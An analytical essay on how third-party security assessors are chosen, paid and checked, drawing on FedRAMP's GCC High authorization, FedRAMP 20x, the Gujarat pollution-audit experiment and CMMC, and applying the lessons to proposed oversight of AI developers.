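Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a Microsoft suite that includes email and Teams meeting software. Agencies and defense companies use it for data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic damage. In March 2026 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP came to authorize it. The investigation drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors, some of them anonymous.

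The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon used it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show the path data takes between servers and where the service encrypts it. Microsoft said diagramming every service in the suite was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the path the data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers then gave Microsoft a template, but they told ProPublica they never received the detail they wanted, even for email. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied it.

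In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company and spent 480 hours on the package, which is about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of those three and a half years were therefore spent waiting rather than examining the product.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor, and the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, agreed. The following summer a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and examined Microsoft's evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services, email and Teams. It found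 basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in an attached report. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product.

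FedRAMP authorized GCC High although its reviewers had mostly been unable to check it. None of this proves that the product was insecure or that Microsoft made a false statement, but some of the unknowns turned out to matter. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China helped to maintain the system, although the department barred non-citizens from such work. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China to maintain the system.

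### What Microsoft, Kratos and GSA replied

Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation throughout and fixed problems where it could. Bergin mainly argues that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so a reviewer could always find something missing. He conceded that Microsoft had not drawn them exactly as FedRAMP wanted. The company says it found other ways to share the information. It also says its platform is unusually broad and serves millions of customers while it is being modernized. According to Microsoft, FedRAMP never sent it the second team's critical findings, and it has met the conditions of the authorization.

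The complaint about standards has some merit, since the reviewers gave Microsoft a template partway through the review rather than a published standard. But Microsoft could see from the template what the reviewers wanted, and other large providers had apparently managed without a published standard.

Bergin also argued that FedRAMP decides who the assessors are, so if it doubted an assessor's answers, it should have raised that with the assessor. This is a fair challenge to the whole design, because it's hard to see what accreditation is for if the overseer has to redo an accredited assessor's work. FedRAMP did eventually raise the matter with Kratos, the second of Microsoft's two assessors. It thought Kratos should be pushing harder and put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to the loss of accreditation.

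Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training. It stands by its assessment and its recommendation of GCC High, and "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required.

GSA says payment by the provider creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The arrangement is not unusual, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. GSA also says it has strengthened the program's governance and oversight since 2020. It did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High.

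### What assessors said in private

FedRAMP recognized that assessors might hesitate to criticize a client, so it encouraged them to report concerns to its reviewers in confidence. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both Coalfire, Microsoft's first assessor, and Kratos used this channel to say they found it difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Coalfire declined to respond. Kratos describes its talks with FedRAMP as ordinary collaboration, and Microsoft says it knows of no private reports and that none would have been necessary. The claim rests on one anonymous source and conflicts with Kratos's official position, but FedRAMP's own trouble getting diagrams makes the claim more plausible.

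A confidential channel lets the overseer hear things that an assessor would not put in writing for fear of losing the client. But the official report, which other agencies read, stays favorable. GSA itself points out that the provider also gets no chance to answer the criticism or fix the problem, and says that assessors should state problems as formal findings. The overseer may also be unable to use the information openly, since the provider could easily guess its source.

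If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP knew in 2020 that its own staff and both assessors were all missing the same information, but it took three years to end the review and authorized the product the following year. The weak point was enforcement rather than detection, because Microsoft could leave the question unanswered and keep its federal customers.

A better arrangement would require every assessment report to list, with dates, the evidence that the assessor requested but did not receive. The client would then have less reason to see an assessor that files such a list as disloyal, because the rules require it. Financial auditors can go further and decline to give an opinion when they lack evidence. FedRAMP's current guidance goes partway toward requiring such a list by telling assessors to report where a security measure failed, lacked support or remained in dispute. The provider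 then puts the assessor's summary into its own package, and the assessor has to check that the provider hasn't changed the summary's meaning.

The confidential channel would still be useful in one case, when a client threatens to replace an assessor unless the assessor softens a finding. Kratos replaced Coalfire during the GCC High assessment, and ProPublica does not say why. An overseer could ask both sides for their reasons whenever a provider changes assessors.

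An AI scheme that let developers hire their own assessors would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an assessor that offends one of them loses a large part of its market. The GCC High case can't show how much the payment itself mattered, because Microsoft's assessors might have been just as stuck if the government had paid them. Experiments that change only who pays the assessor are better evidence of the effect of payment.

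### When the provider's staff deceive the assessor

A client can fool even an assessor who has no wish to please it. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform from March 2020 to at least November 2021. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) does not name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services.

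According to the indictment, the manager was repeatedly warned that the platform lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. The manager allegedly claimed that the platform met FedRAMP's requirements for the most sensitive systems, hid its shortcomings from assessors in 2020 and 2021, and told others to conceal its true state during tests and demonstrations. The manager had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, when ProPublica reported on the case. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention.

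The charges include two counts of obstructing a federal audit, each carrying up to five years in prison. These seem to correspond to the two audits by privately hired assessors. If a court agrees that such an audit counts as federal, an employee who lies to an assessor will face a personal risk of prison, which a company's civil settlement doesn't create.

If the allegations are true, the assessors watched staged demonstrations. A demonstration shows only what the provider's staff choose to show, so an assessor needs a way to inspect the live system without their help. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) now requires assessors to examine security measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and warns them not to rely on documents or screenshots. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be for the assessor to choose the test prompts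 and run them on the deployed model, instead of watching the developer's staff run a prepared set.

### Why it was too late to refuse

The Justice Department's approval in 2020 led other agencies to adopt GCC High, and defense companies such as Boeing bought it as well. Rogers and her colleagues also came to have a stake in the result, since the department would have had to answer for the choice if FedRAMP refused and a serious breach followed. (Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says there was no connection with the authorization.)

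Simple arithmetic shows why prior use makes it so hard to refuse a product. Let b be how much more a service is worth to an agency than the best alternative, h the expected harm from its security risks beyond those of the alternative, and s the cost of switching away from it. Before the agency adopts the service, refusal is the better choice if

h > b

After adoption, refusal is better only if

h > b + s

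Suppose that b is $2 million, h is $4 million and s is $5 million. An overseer that decides early should refuse the service, because $4 million is more than $2 million. One that decides late should approve it, because refusal would now cost the agency b + s, or $7 million, which is more than $4 million. The product and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the switching costs alone change the decision. Wide use is not by itself a reason for approval, because the number of agencies multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

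FedRAMP's team may therefore have chosen the cheaper option in late 2024. The mistake was letting agencies take on switching costs earlier, without a deadline for the review. Routinely approving products already in use also rewards the providers whose products spread fastest. But the delay also had a drawback for Microsoft. According to a Justice Department official, Bergin complained that the long review was holding back sales.

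An AI scheme would almost certainly have this problem, because developers release models long before an outside assessment could finish. A buyer can limit the problem by allowing use during the review only for a fixed number of users and until a fixed date, after which approval lapses automatically, much as conditional status does for defense contractors whose remediation plans run late. It can also keep s low, for example by requiring that its software work with at least two developers' models. Switching models should be easier than replacing an email system, but it gets harder once an agency has built years of procedures around one model.

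FedRAMP may be repeating the pattern. In a November 2026 blog post, it said that agencies already make wide use of products that hold only pilot certifications under its new process, but that it lacks the data to show how wide (quoted in Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Since July 2026, the Marketplace has also stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse an authorization (FedRAMP, 2026). Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell when a product is becoming too widely used to refuse.

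### An overseer with fewer staff

The Trump administration cut FedRAMP's staff and budget in 2025, after the decision on GCC High, so the cuts can't explain that decision. But they affect who checks that Microsoft keeps to the conditions. ProPublica reports that about two dozen employees remain and that the annual budget is $10 million, the lowest in a decade.

In the meantime, annual authorizations have risen from 49 in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), to 144 in fiscal 2025, according to a FedRAMP timeline. GSA estimated that the time per authorization had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. Two dozen people who each work 1,800 hours a year could spend 300 hours on each of 144 products if they did nothing else. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High before giving up. Most products are much simpler, and some of the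 old waiting time was surely wasted, but reviewers would have little time for another difficult case.

The program has also redefined its job. A White House memo in 2024 required FedRAMP to be capable of rigorous reviews. In its reply to ProPublica, GSA said that FedRAMP does not have to judge whether a service is secure enough, only to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP (2025) presents this as an improvement on trying to eliminate all risk. That division of labor makes sense if agencies can use the information, but some told GAO that they lacked the money and staff even to sponsor a provider. When neither FedRAMP nor the agency reviews a service closely, the government is relying on the provider and the assessor that the provider pays.

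An AI scheme would also face this risk if its budget depended on yearly political decisions. It could at least tie the overseer's staffing to the number of systems under assessment and publish how many hours its own reviewers spend on each one.

### Machine-checked indicators in FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a process that replaces much of the written security plan with Key Security Indicators. Each indicator describes an outcome, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes to the system. The provider writes software that continually checks whether its service achieves the outcome, and publishes the results in machine-readable form. A provider no longer needs an agency sponsor.

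Suppose a provider uses a firewall to block unwanted traffic. Under the old approach, it might have written a paragraph about the firewall. Under the 2026 rules, it must first show that the blocking rules are in place, which FedRAMP calls verification, and then that they stop the traffic, which it calls validation. ISO/IEC use these two words differently. Verification in FedRAMP's sense is close to a practice criterion, and validation is close to an outcome criterion.

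Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that four certification classes have replaced the low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP (2026) requires more automated checks for classes with higher stakes.

| Class | Old equivalent | Yearly test by a FedRAMP assessor | Automated checks per indicator | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
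| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | Required | At least 1 recommended | 12 pilots |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 required | 1 full, about 14 pilots |
| D | High | Required | At least 4 required | None |

A provider can get Class A, the lowest class, based on another recent security audit, such as SOC 2, which is common in the private sector. Class A therefore doesn't require an assessor that FedRAMP oversees.

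The early results are mostly about speed and demand. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot, which ran from April to September 2025, attracted 26 complete applications, of which FedRAMP reviewed 13 in that time. A second pilot at the moderate level drew 14 qualifying applications. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in the fall of 2026, and Will reports that nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. FedRAMP says the indicators improve both confidence and security, but it has not published a comparison of breaches or missed flaws under the two approaches.

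The new rules partly address Microsoft's complaint about unwritten standards. FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning demands that aren't in the written requirements. But it has also stopped supplying templates, and providers can largely choose how to present their evidence. After the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely they had to test. A provider and a reviewer could still argue for months over whether the evidence is sufficient. Such arguments would be even more likely in an AI scheme, because people disagree about what counts as an adequate dangerous-capability test. The scheme could publish worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable evidence before the first assessment, and reject any application that is still incomplete after two requests.

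Machine checks also depend on who writes them. If a provider runs 100 servers and its software checks only 90, the software can report a perfect result while the other ten are unsecured. The assessor therefore has to examine the code of the checks and compare the list of servers with an independent record. The pilot gives some support for this, since FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors had examined the code. The provider still chooses and pays the assessor, so 20x does little about that conflict of interest.

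Providers also judge how important their own changes are. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers must give 30 business days' notice of a "transformative" change but need not report a "routine recurring" one. An AI developer under a similar rule could call a new model a routine update, which is one more reason to define in advance what counts as a new release.

AI companies' FedRAMP certificates are also easy to misread. They concern the security of the cloud service and the data in it, so Perplexity's certificate is no evidence about what its models might help a user do. Agencies that want assurance about the models' behavior need a separate assessment.

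The hardest test of 20x will be Class D, the class for data as sensitive as that in GCC High. FedRAMP has issued no 20x certification in that class, and it published proposed requirements for a pilot only in October 2026. Providers of products built up over decades may struggle there, because if they can't map where their data goes, they will also have trouble writing checks that cover every route.

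## How assessors are chosen, paid and re-checked

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence than the GCC High case on whether assessors report differently when someone other than the client hires and pays them. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how half of a group of factories got their pollution auditors. They then had someone other than the auditors measure the pollution again.

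### Strict rules and unreliable audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A factory with high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditors measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases and sent their report to the factory and the regulator.

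The system was strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with suitable science or engineering degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw a firm's certification over an inaccurate report and void the firm's other reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

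But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the prices suggest that many auditors didn't do the work. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

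### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
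3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced, and half of them took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

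The colleges had no commercial reason to be lenient. They were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they could not compete with the auditors they checked or get work from the plants in the study.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. Nobody warned the auditors of those plants, and the regulator never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports in both groups with independent checks made at the same pipe or chimney shortly afterwards.

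### Readings just inside the limit

The readings for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, showed the clearest sign of false reporting. Auditors put 93% of control plants within the legal limit, and 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 41% within the limit and 19% in that band.

Honest readings can bunch just inside a limit if plants spend only as much on filters as they need to, or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. But then the back-check readings would have bunched there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Some auditors seem to have written down a passing number without measuring anything, which made a few clean plants look dirtier than they were.

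Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at control plants were within the limit, and the auditors' readings were within it 29 percentage points more often. Since 44% of readings should have shown a violation, auditors concealed about two-thirds of the violations. Some of the gap may exist because plants knew the audit dates in advance and ran their filters properly only on those days. But plants in the new system also knew the dates, and their gap was much smaller.

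The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, from 29 readings in 100 to about 5, but did not end them. Auditors of plants under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared readings from the same firm and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at control plants. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. Accreditation would have had trouble sorting these auditors, because it approves or rejects a firm as a whole, and the same firm was fairly truthful for one client and untruthful for another.

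### Cleaner factories, where the regulator would act

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at plants in the other group. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation (how widely readings vary) was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater was not cleaned further. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with a legal limit of 30.

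Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers found good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

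The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains why only the worst plants cleaned up. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded it tenfold. Owners of moderately dirty plants therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. FedRAMP had the same weakness with GCC High.

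Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant, including pollution control equipment, and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Four changes tested as one package

Every treated plant got the whole package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show what a central pool, or any other part, would achieve by itself.

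The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, which would weaken the effect of back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than the work cost, they would still skip the measurements. Without back-checks, auditors could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant.

The evidence for individual parts of the scheme is weaker. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after falling throughout the first year, while the control group showed no such jump. Late in the study, auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at control plants, presumably because they realized someone might check those too. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused the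 changes. Still, both suggest that the back-checks and the bonus mattered. A scheme that only moved the fees into a central pool would copy the part with the least evidence of its own.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Each year, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit. In the control group, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to stay out, and the developers with the most to hide could likewise stay out of a voluntary AI scheme.

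### The odds of catching an assessor

A back-check rate of 20% may seem low, since a single false report escapes four times in five. But an assessor who makes a habit of false reports takes the risk again each time. If someone back-checks a share r of reports at random, and a back-check reveals a false report with probability d, the chance of catching an assessor who files n false reports at least once is

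1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

With r at 20%, this gives:

| False reports | Chance of at least one detection if every back-check reveals the truth | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

Back-checks therefore put more pressure on the assessor than on the client. A factory that wants one false report this year faces a 20% risk of being caught, while an auditor who writes false reports for ten such factories will almost certainly be caught. An assessor with a lot to lose should refuse to write a false report even when the client is willing to take the risk.

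Whether leniency is profitable for an assessor depends on the penalty and the chance of detection. Suppose a lenient report brings in $20,000 of extra business, and the assessor's accreditation is worth $500,000 in future profits. If detection ends the accreditation, a 20% chance of being caught costs the assessor $100,000 on average, far more than the lenient report earns. At a back-check rate of 2%, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and leniency becomes profitable. The overseer also has to be willing to withdraw the accreditation. Gujarat's rules had allowed this for years, but auditors in the control group were still dishonest, probably because nobody was checking their readings.

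Back-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest assessor of AI developers because there are so few developers to assess. An assessor might have only two clients, and if it files false reports on both, back-checking 20% of reports would catch it 36% of the time. To match the 67% chance of catching an assessor that files five false reports, the overseer would have to back-check 43% of reports. With so few assessments in total, it might as well re-examine part of every one.

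### From chimneys to governance

Some criteria for an AI developer, like pollution readings, should give the same result whoever checks them. For example, two people who compare the date of a dangerous-capability test with the date when staff first used the model should get the same answer. Other criteria require judgment. If a test gives a worrying result and the developer releases the model with extra safeguards, one competent assessor may find the response adequate while another does not. On these criteria, a back-check that disagrees with the assessor is only weak evidence that the assessor was wrong.

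The bonus formula in Gujarat suggests a way to handle honest disagreement. It averaged the signed differences between the auditor's and the colleges' readings across nine pollutants, rather than penalizing each wrong reading, so random errors tended to cancel out while consistent bias remained.

An AI scheme could do the same with verdicts. In the CMMI pilot, two teams disagreed on about 6% of goals. If honest assessors disagree that often, an overseer who rechecks 100 of an assessor's verdicts should find about six disagreements, with the assessor more lenient than the recheck in roughly half of them. Suppose the overseer instead finds 14 disagreements, and the assessor was more lenient in 12. If leniency and strictness were equally likely, 12 or more lenient verdicts out of 14 would occur less than 1% of the time. The overseer could therefore see that the assessor leans one way without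 knowing who was right in any particular case. This works only if the people doing the back-checks don't lean toward the client themselves.

Back-checks are harder to time for AI developers than for factories. A factory's emissions can change between the audit and the back-check, but the factory can't change what it emitted on the day of the audit. A developer can write a missing test record in the days after its assessor leaves, which would make an assessor who wrongly passed it look accurate. Assessors should therefore keep dated copies of the evidence they relied on, and the back-checker should compare these with the originals as well as checking how things stand now.

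Random assignment would also work less well with three qualified assessors than with the 30 or 40 firms in Gujarat, because a developer could guess which assessor it would get and would keep getting the same ones. An assessor may need months to understand how a developer trains and releases its models. In such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning assessors for more than a year, as with financial auditors who must learn a client's books. Longer assignments give the assessor and developer more time to become friendly, but that matters less if the developer has no say in whether the assessor returns.

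### Six ways to choose and pay

A developer could pay for its own assessment without choosing the assessor. If it paid a fixed fee to an overseer that picked the assessor, the assessor would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of more work. The table gives the main weakness of each of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | The organization picks an assessor and pays it | A lenient assessor wins more clients |
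| Central pool | An overseer assigns assessors and pays them a set fee from a common fund | Assessors earn the same for careless work unless someone rechecks it |
| Levy | A law makes every organization in the industry pay into the fund | It needs legislation, and the industry can lobby to keep it too small |
| User pays | Buyers or investors commission the assessment | Others can use the result without paying, so users commission too few |
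| Government assessor | Public employees do the work | Budgets and hiring may not keep up with demand |
| Mandatory rotation | The client has to change assessors after a set number of years | The client still picks the next one |

By far the most common arrangement is for the client to pay its own assessor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired its own auditor in every market they knew of. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which suggests that the money influenced the ratings.

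Investors and buyers are not always neutral either, as the Justice Department's support for GCC High suggests.

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of mandatory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress left it out. The evidence from Gujarat is discouraging, because its three-year limit applied throughout the control group and auditors there still concealed most violations. Rotation may stop an assessor from becoming too close to one client, but it also means that every assessor is always looking for the next client and has to consider its reputation.

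A smaller reform still lets the client choose its assessor but requires it to pay upfront. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings this way. The client then can't withhold the fee over a bad result, though it can still choose a different assessor next time.

Government assessors have no clients to lose, and they exposed LOGZONE's inflated score. But Gujarat introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing, and its regulator had about 20,000 plants to monitor. There are few AI companies, so having enough staff is less of a problem than paying the salaries needed to hire people who understand the models.

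A levy-funded pool with assigned assessors would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. But the money for Gujarat's pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would accept a levy.

### Approving assessors for defense work

All of these arrangements need enough competent assessors, who can be hard to find, as US defense contracting shows. The Cyber AB authorizes outside firms to carry out CMMC assessments after they meet 12 requirements.

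The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 authorized firms. All had met ten of the 12 requirements, but The Cyber AB had authorized them without making sure they met both of the others. It had authorized two firms without keeping their signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the quality control lead held the right certificate. It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead on staff or under contract.

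These failures to check do not prove that any firm was unqualified. The DoD Inspector General traced them to the department's chief information officer, who had no process for making sure that The Cyber AB authorized only firms that met the requirements. When the auditors published their report in January 2025, five of their ten recommendations were unresolved, including one to create such a process.

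The Cyber AB may also have a conflict of interest. Its contract costs the department nothing, while firms that want authorization pay application and activation fees. A body that relies on such fees has some reason to approve applicants, much as an assessor has some reason to pass its clients.

The Cyber AB has to check that a firm meets ten requirements, including a background check, an interview, insurance, an appeals process and qualified staff, but none of the ten tests whether the firm's ratings are correct. In Gujarat, auditors with the right degrees and certificates still invented readings, and only repeating their measurements exposed them.

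### Too few assessors for 80,000 companies

*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, May 2026) reported that, according to experts, the program needed thousands of outside assessors and had only around 100. If all roughly 80,000 affected companies needed a new certificate every three years, each of the 100 assessors would have to complete 267 assessments a year, more than one every working day.

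A shortage of assessors both helps and hurts honesty. An assessor with a long waiting list can easily replace a lost client, so a contractor that threatens to go elsewhere has less power than a merchant shopping for a payment card scan. But the assessor also earns more by working faster, and a quick assessment usually favors the client because missing a gap takes less time than documenting one. An overseer under pressure to end the shortage will also be tempted to vet new assessors less carefully, and The Cyber AB was already overlooking problems when there were few assessors.

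A shortage of assessors was one reason the War Department suspended mandatory outside assessments on July 13, 2026. In the department's announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), chief information officer Kirsten Davies said there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations by the November deadline. Davies put more emphasis on cost, and SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs.

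The suspension removes only part of that cost. Contractors still have to meet the same 110 requirements and report their own scores, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that they can still face enforcement. The Small Business Administration's estimate of $388,600 to get ready was for a business that assesses itself, so that business saves nothing from the suspension. Others save the assessor's fee, the wait and the work of preparing for a visit. A company that saves much more than that may no longer intend to meet all the requirements.

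### The reform since the suspension

A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. In its request for information, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduces, the task force asked companies to name their five most prohibitive costs or burdens and the security measures that reduced risk the most. It also asked for views on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", which suggests that the department was considering a larger role for self-assessment. Another question was whether companies' self-assessments had improved their security or were performed "only for compliance purposes".

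SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that over half of the respondents supported the pause. This is good evidence that the program was a burden but little evidence about whether outside assessments work, because many respondents were companies that would have had to pay for them. Davies also wanted a more dynamic program that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism has some merit, since payment card companies often fell out of compliance within months of passing, but self-assessments have the same limitation and are less credible.

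The Cyber AB told the task force that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that contractors' self-assessments have already failed. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it authorizes the third parties. However, the false scores of MORSECORP and LOGZONE and contractors' falling confidence in the scores they report support the conclusion.

On September 9, two days before the 60-day period ended, the department was still working through the responses. Federal News Network reported that the task force had outlined its changes by late October.

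The department still assesses some contractors itself and could check many more with partial assessments. If inspectors visited one contractor in five each year, unannounced, and rechecked ten of the 110 requirements at random, they would make 160,000 checks across 80,000 companies, about as many as in 1,450 full assessments. Travel and preparation would add to the work, but it would still be a small fraction of the 27,000 assessments a year that the suspended phase could have required. A contractor with ten false answers would have a 63% chance of being caught in any one visit. Given the odds of being visited, that is about 13% a year and 33% over three years. Triple damages start to deter a calculating contractor at roughly that three-year level, and inspectors could raise the chance of detection by concentrating on the requirements that companies most often fail.

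## Maturity scales and scorecards for AI developers

Several organizations already rate AI developers or publish the developers' self-reports. These organizations work mostly from documents the developers wrote, and none assigns assessors or makes unannounced back-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Five of these instruments have published methods. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, turned a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into a maturity questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and grades nine companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored how much 13 companies reveal about their main general-purpose models. SaferAI, a French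 nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* publishes companies' answers to a set of questions, at the request of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.)

| Instrument | Criteria | Rating | Evidence | If the company does not answer |
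|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-based questionnaire | 60 statements in 9 topics | 1 to 5 for each statement, then averages | Whatever the evaluator cites | An outsider can score its public documents |
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators in 6 domains | Experts' letter grades, averaged | Public documents, model benchmarks, press reports and a company survey | Experts grade the rest of the evidence |
| Transparency Index | 100 yes-or-no indicators | Points out of 100 | A report by the company or the researchers | The researchers write the report or leave the company out |
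| SaferAI's ratings | 65 criteria in 2025 | 0% to 100% | Published safety frameworks | The published framework still counts |
| Hiroshima framework | 39 open questions | None | The company's own answers | Nothing appears |

### How evidence becomes a rating

An evaluator using the NIST-based questionnaire rates statements about a company from 1 to 5. One statement is that the company regularly evaluates and documents security problems. For each statement, the evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high: how much of the recommended work the company does, how robust that work is (for example, whether it is regular, systematic and properly funded), and how many kinds of people have a say in it. Low is worth 1 point, medium 2 and high 3. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points give 2, 6 or 7 give 3, 8 give 4, and 9 give 5.

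A developer whose security tests are thorough and well funded, but which consults nobody outside the security team, gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and a score of 3. A developer that is middling in all three respects gets 6 points and the same score. The evaluator can then average the scores by type of activity or risk, so good work on privacy can hide poor work on security unless the reader looks at the separate scores.

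The Safety Index relies more on expert judgment. Seven experts received the evidence in June 2026 and graded the domains closest to their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

Averaging hides the top companies' weak areas. Anthropic gets a C+ overall, with four grades of B- or better, a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. If the weakest domain set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Like other weakest-area rules, this one would hide the difference between Meta, which has a D+ overall, and Mistral, which came last.

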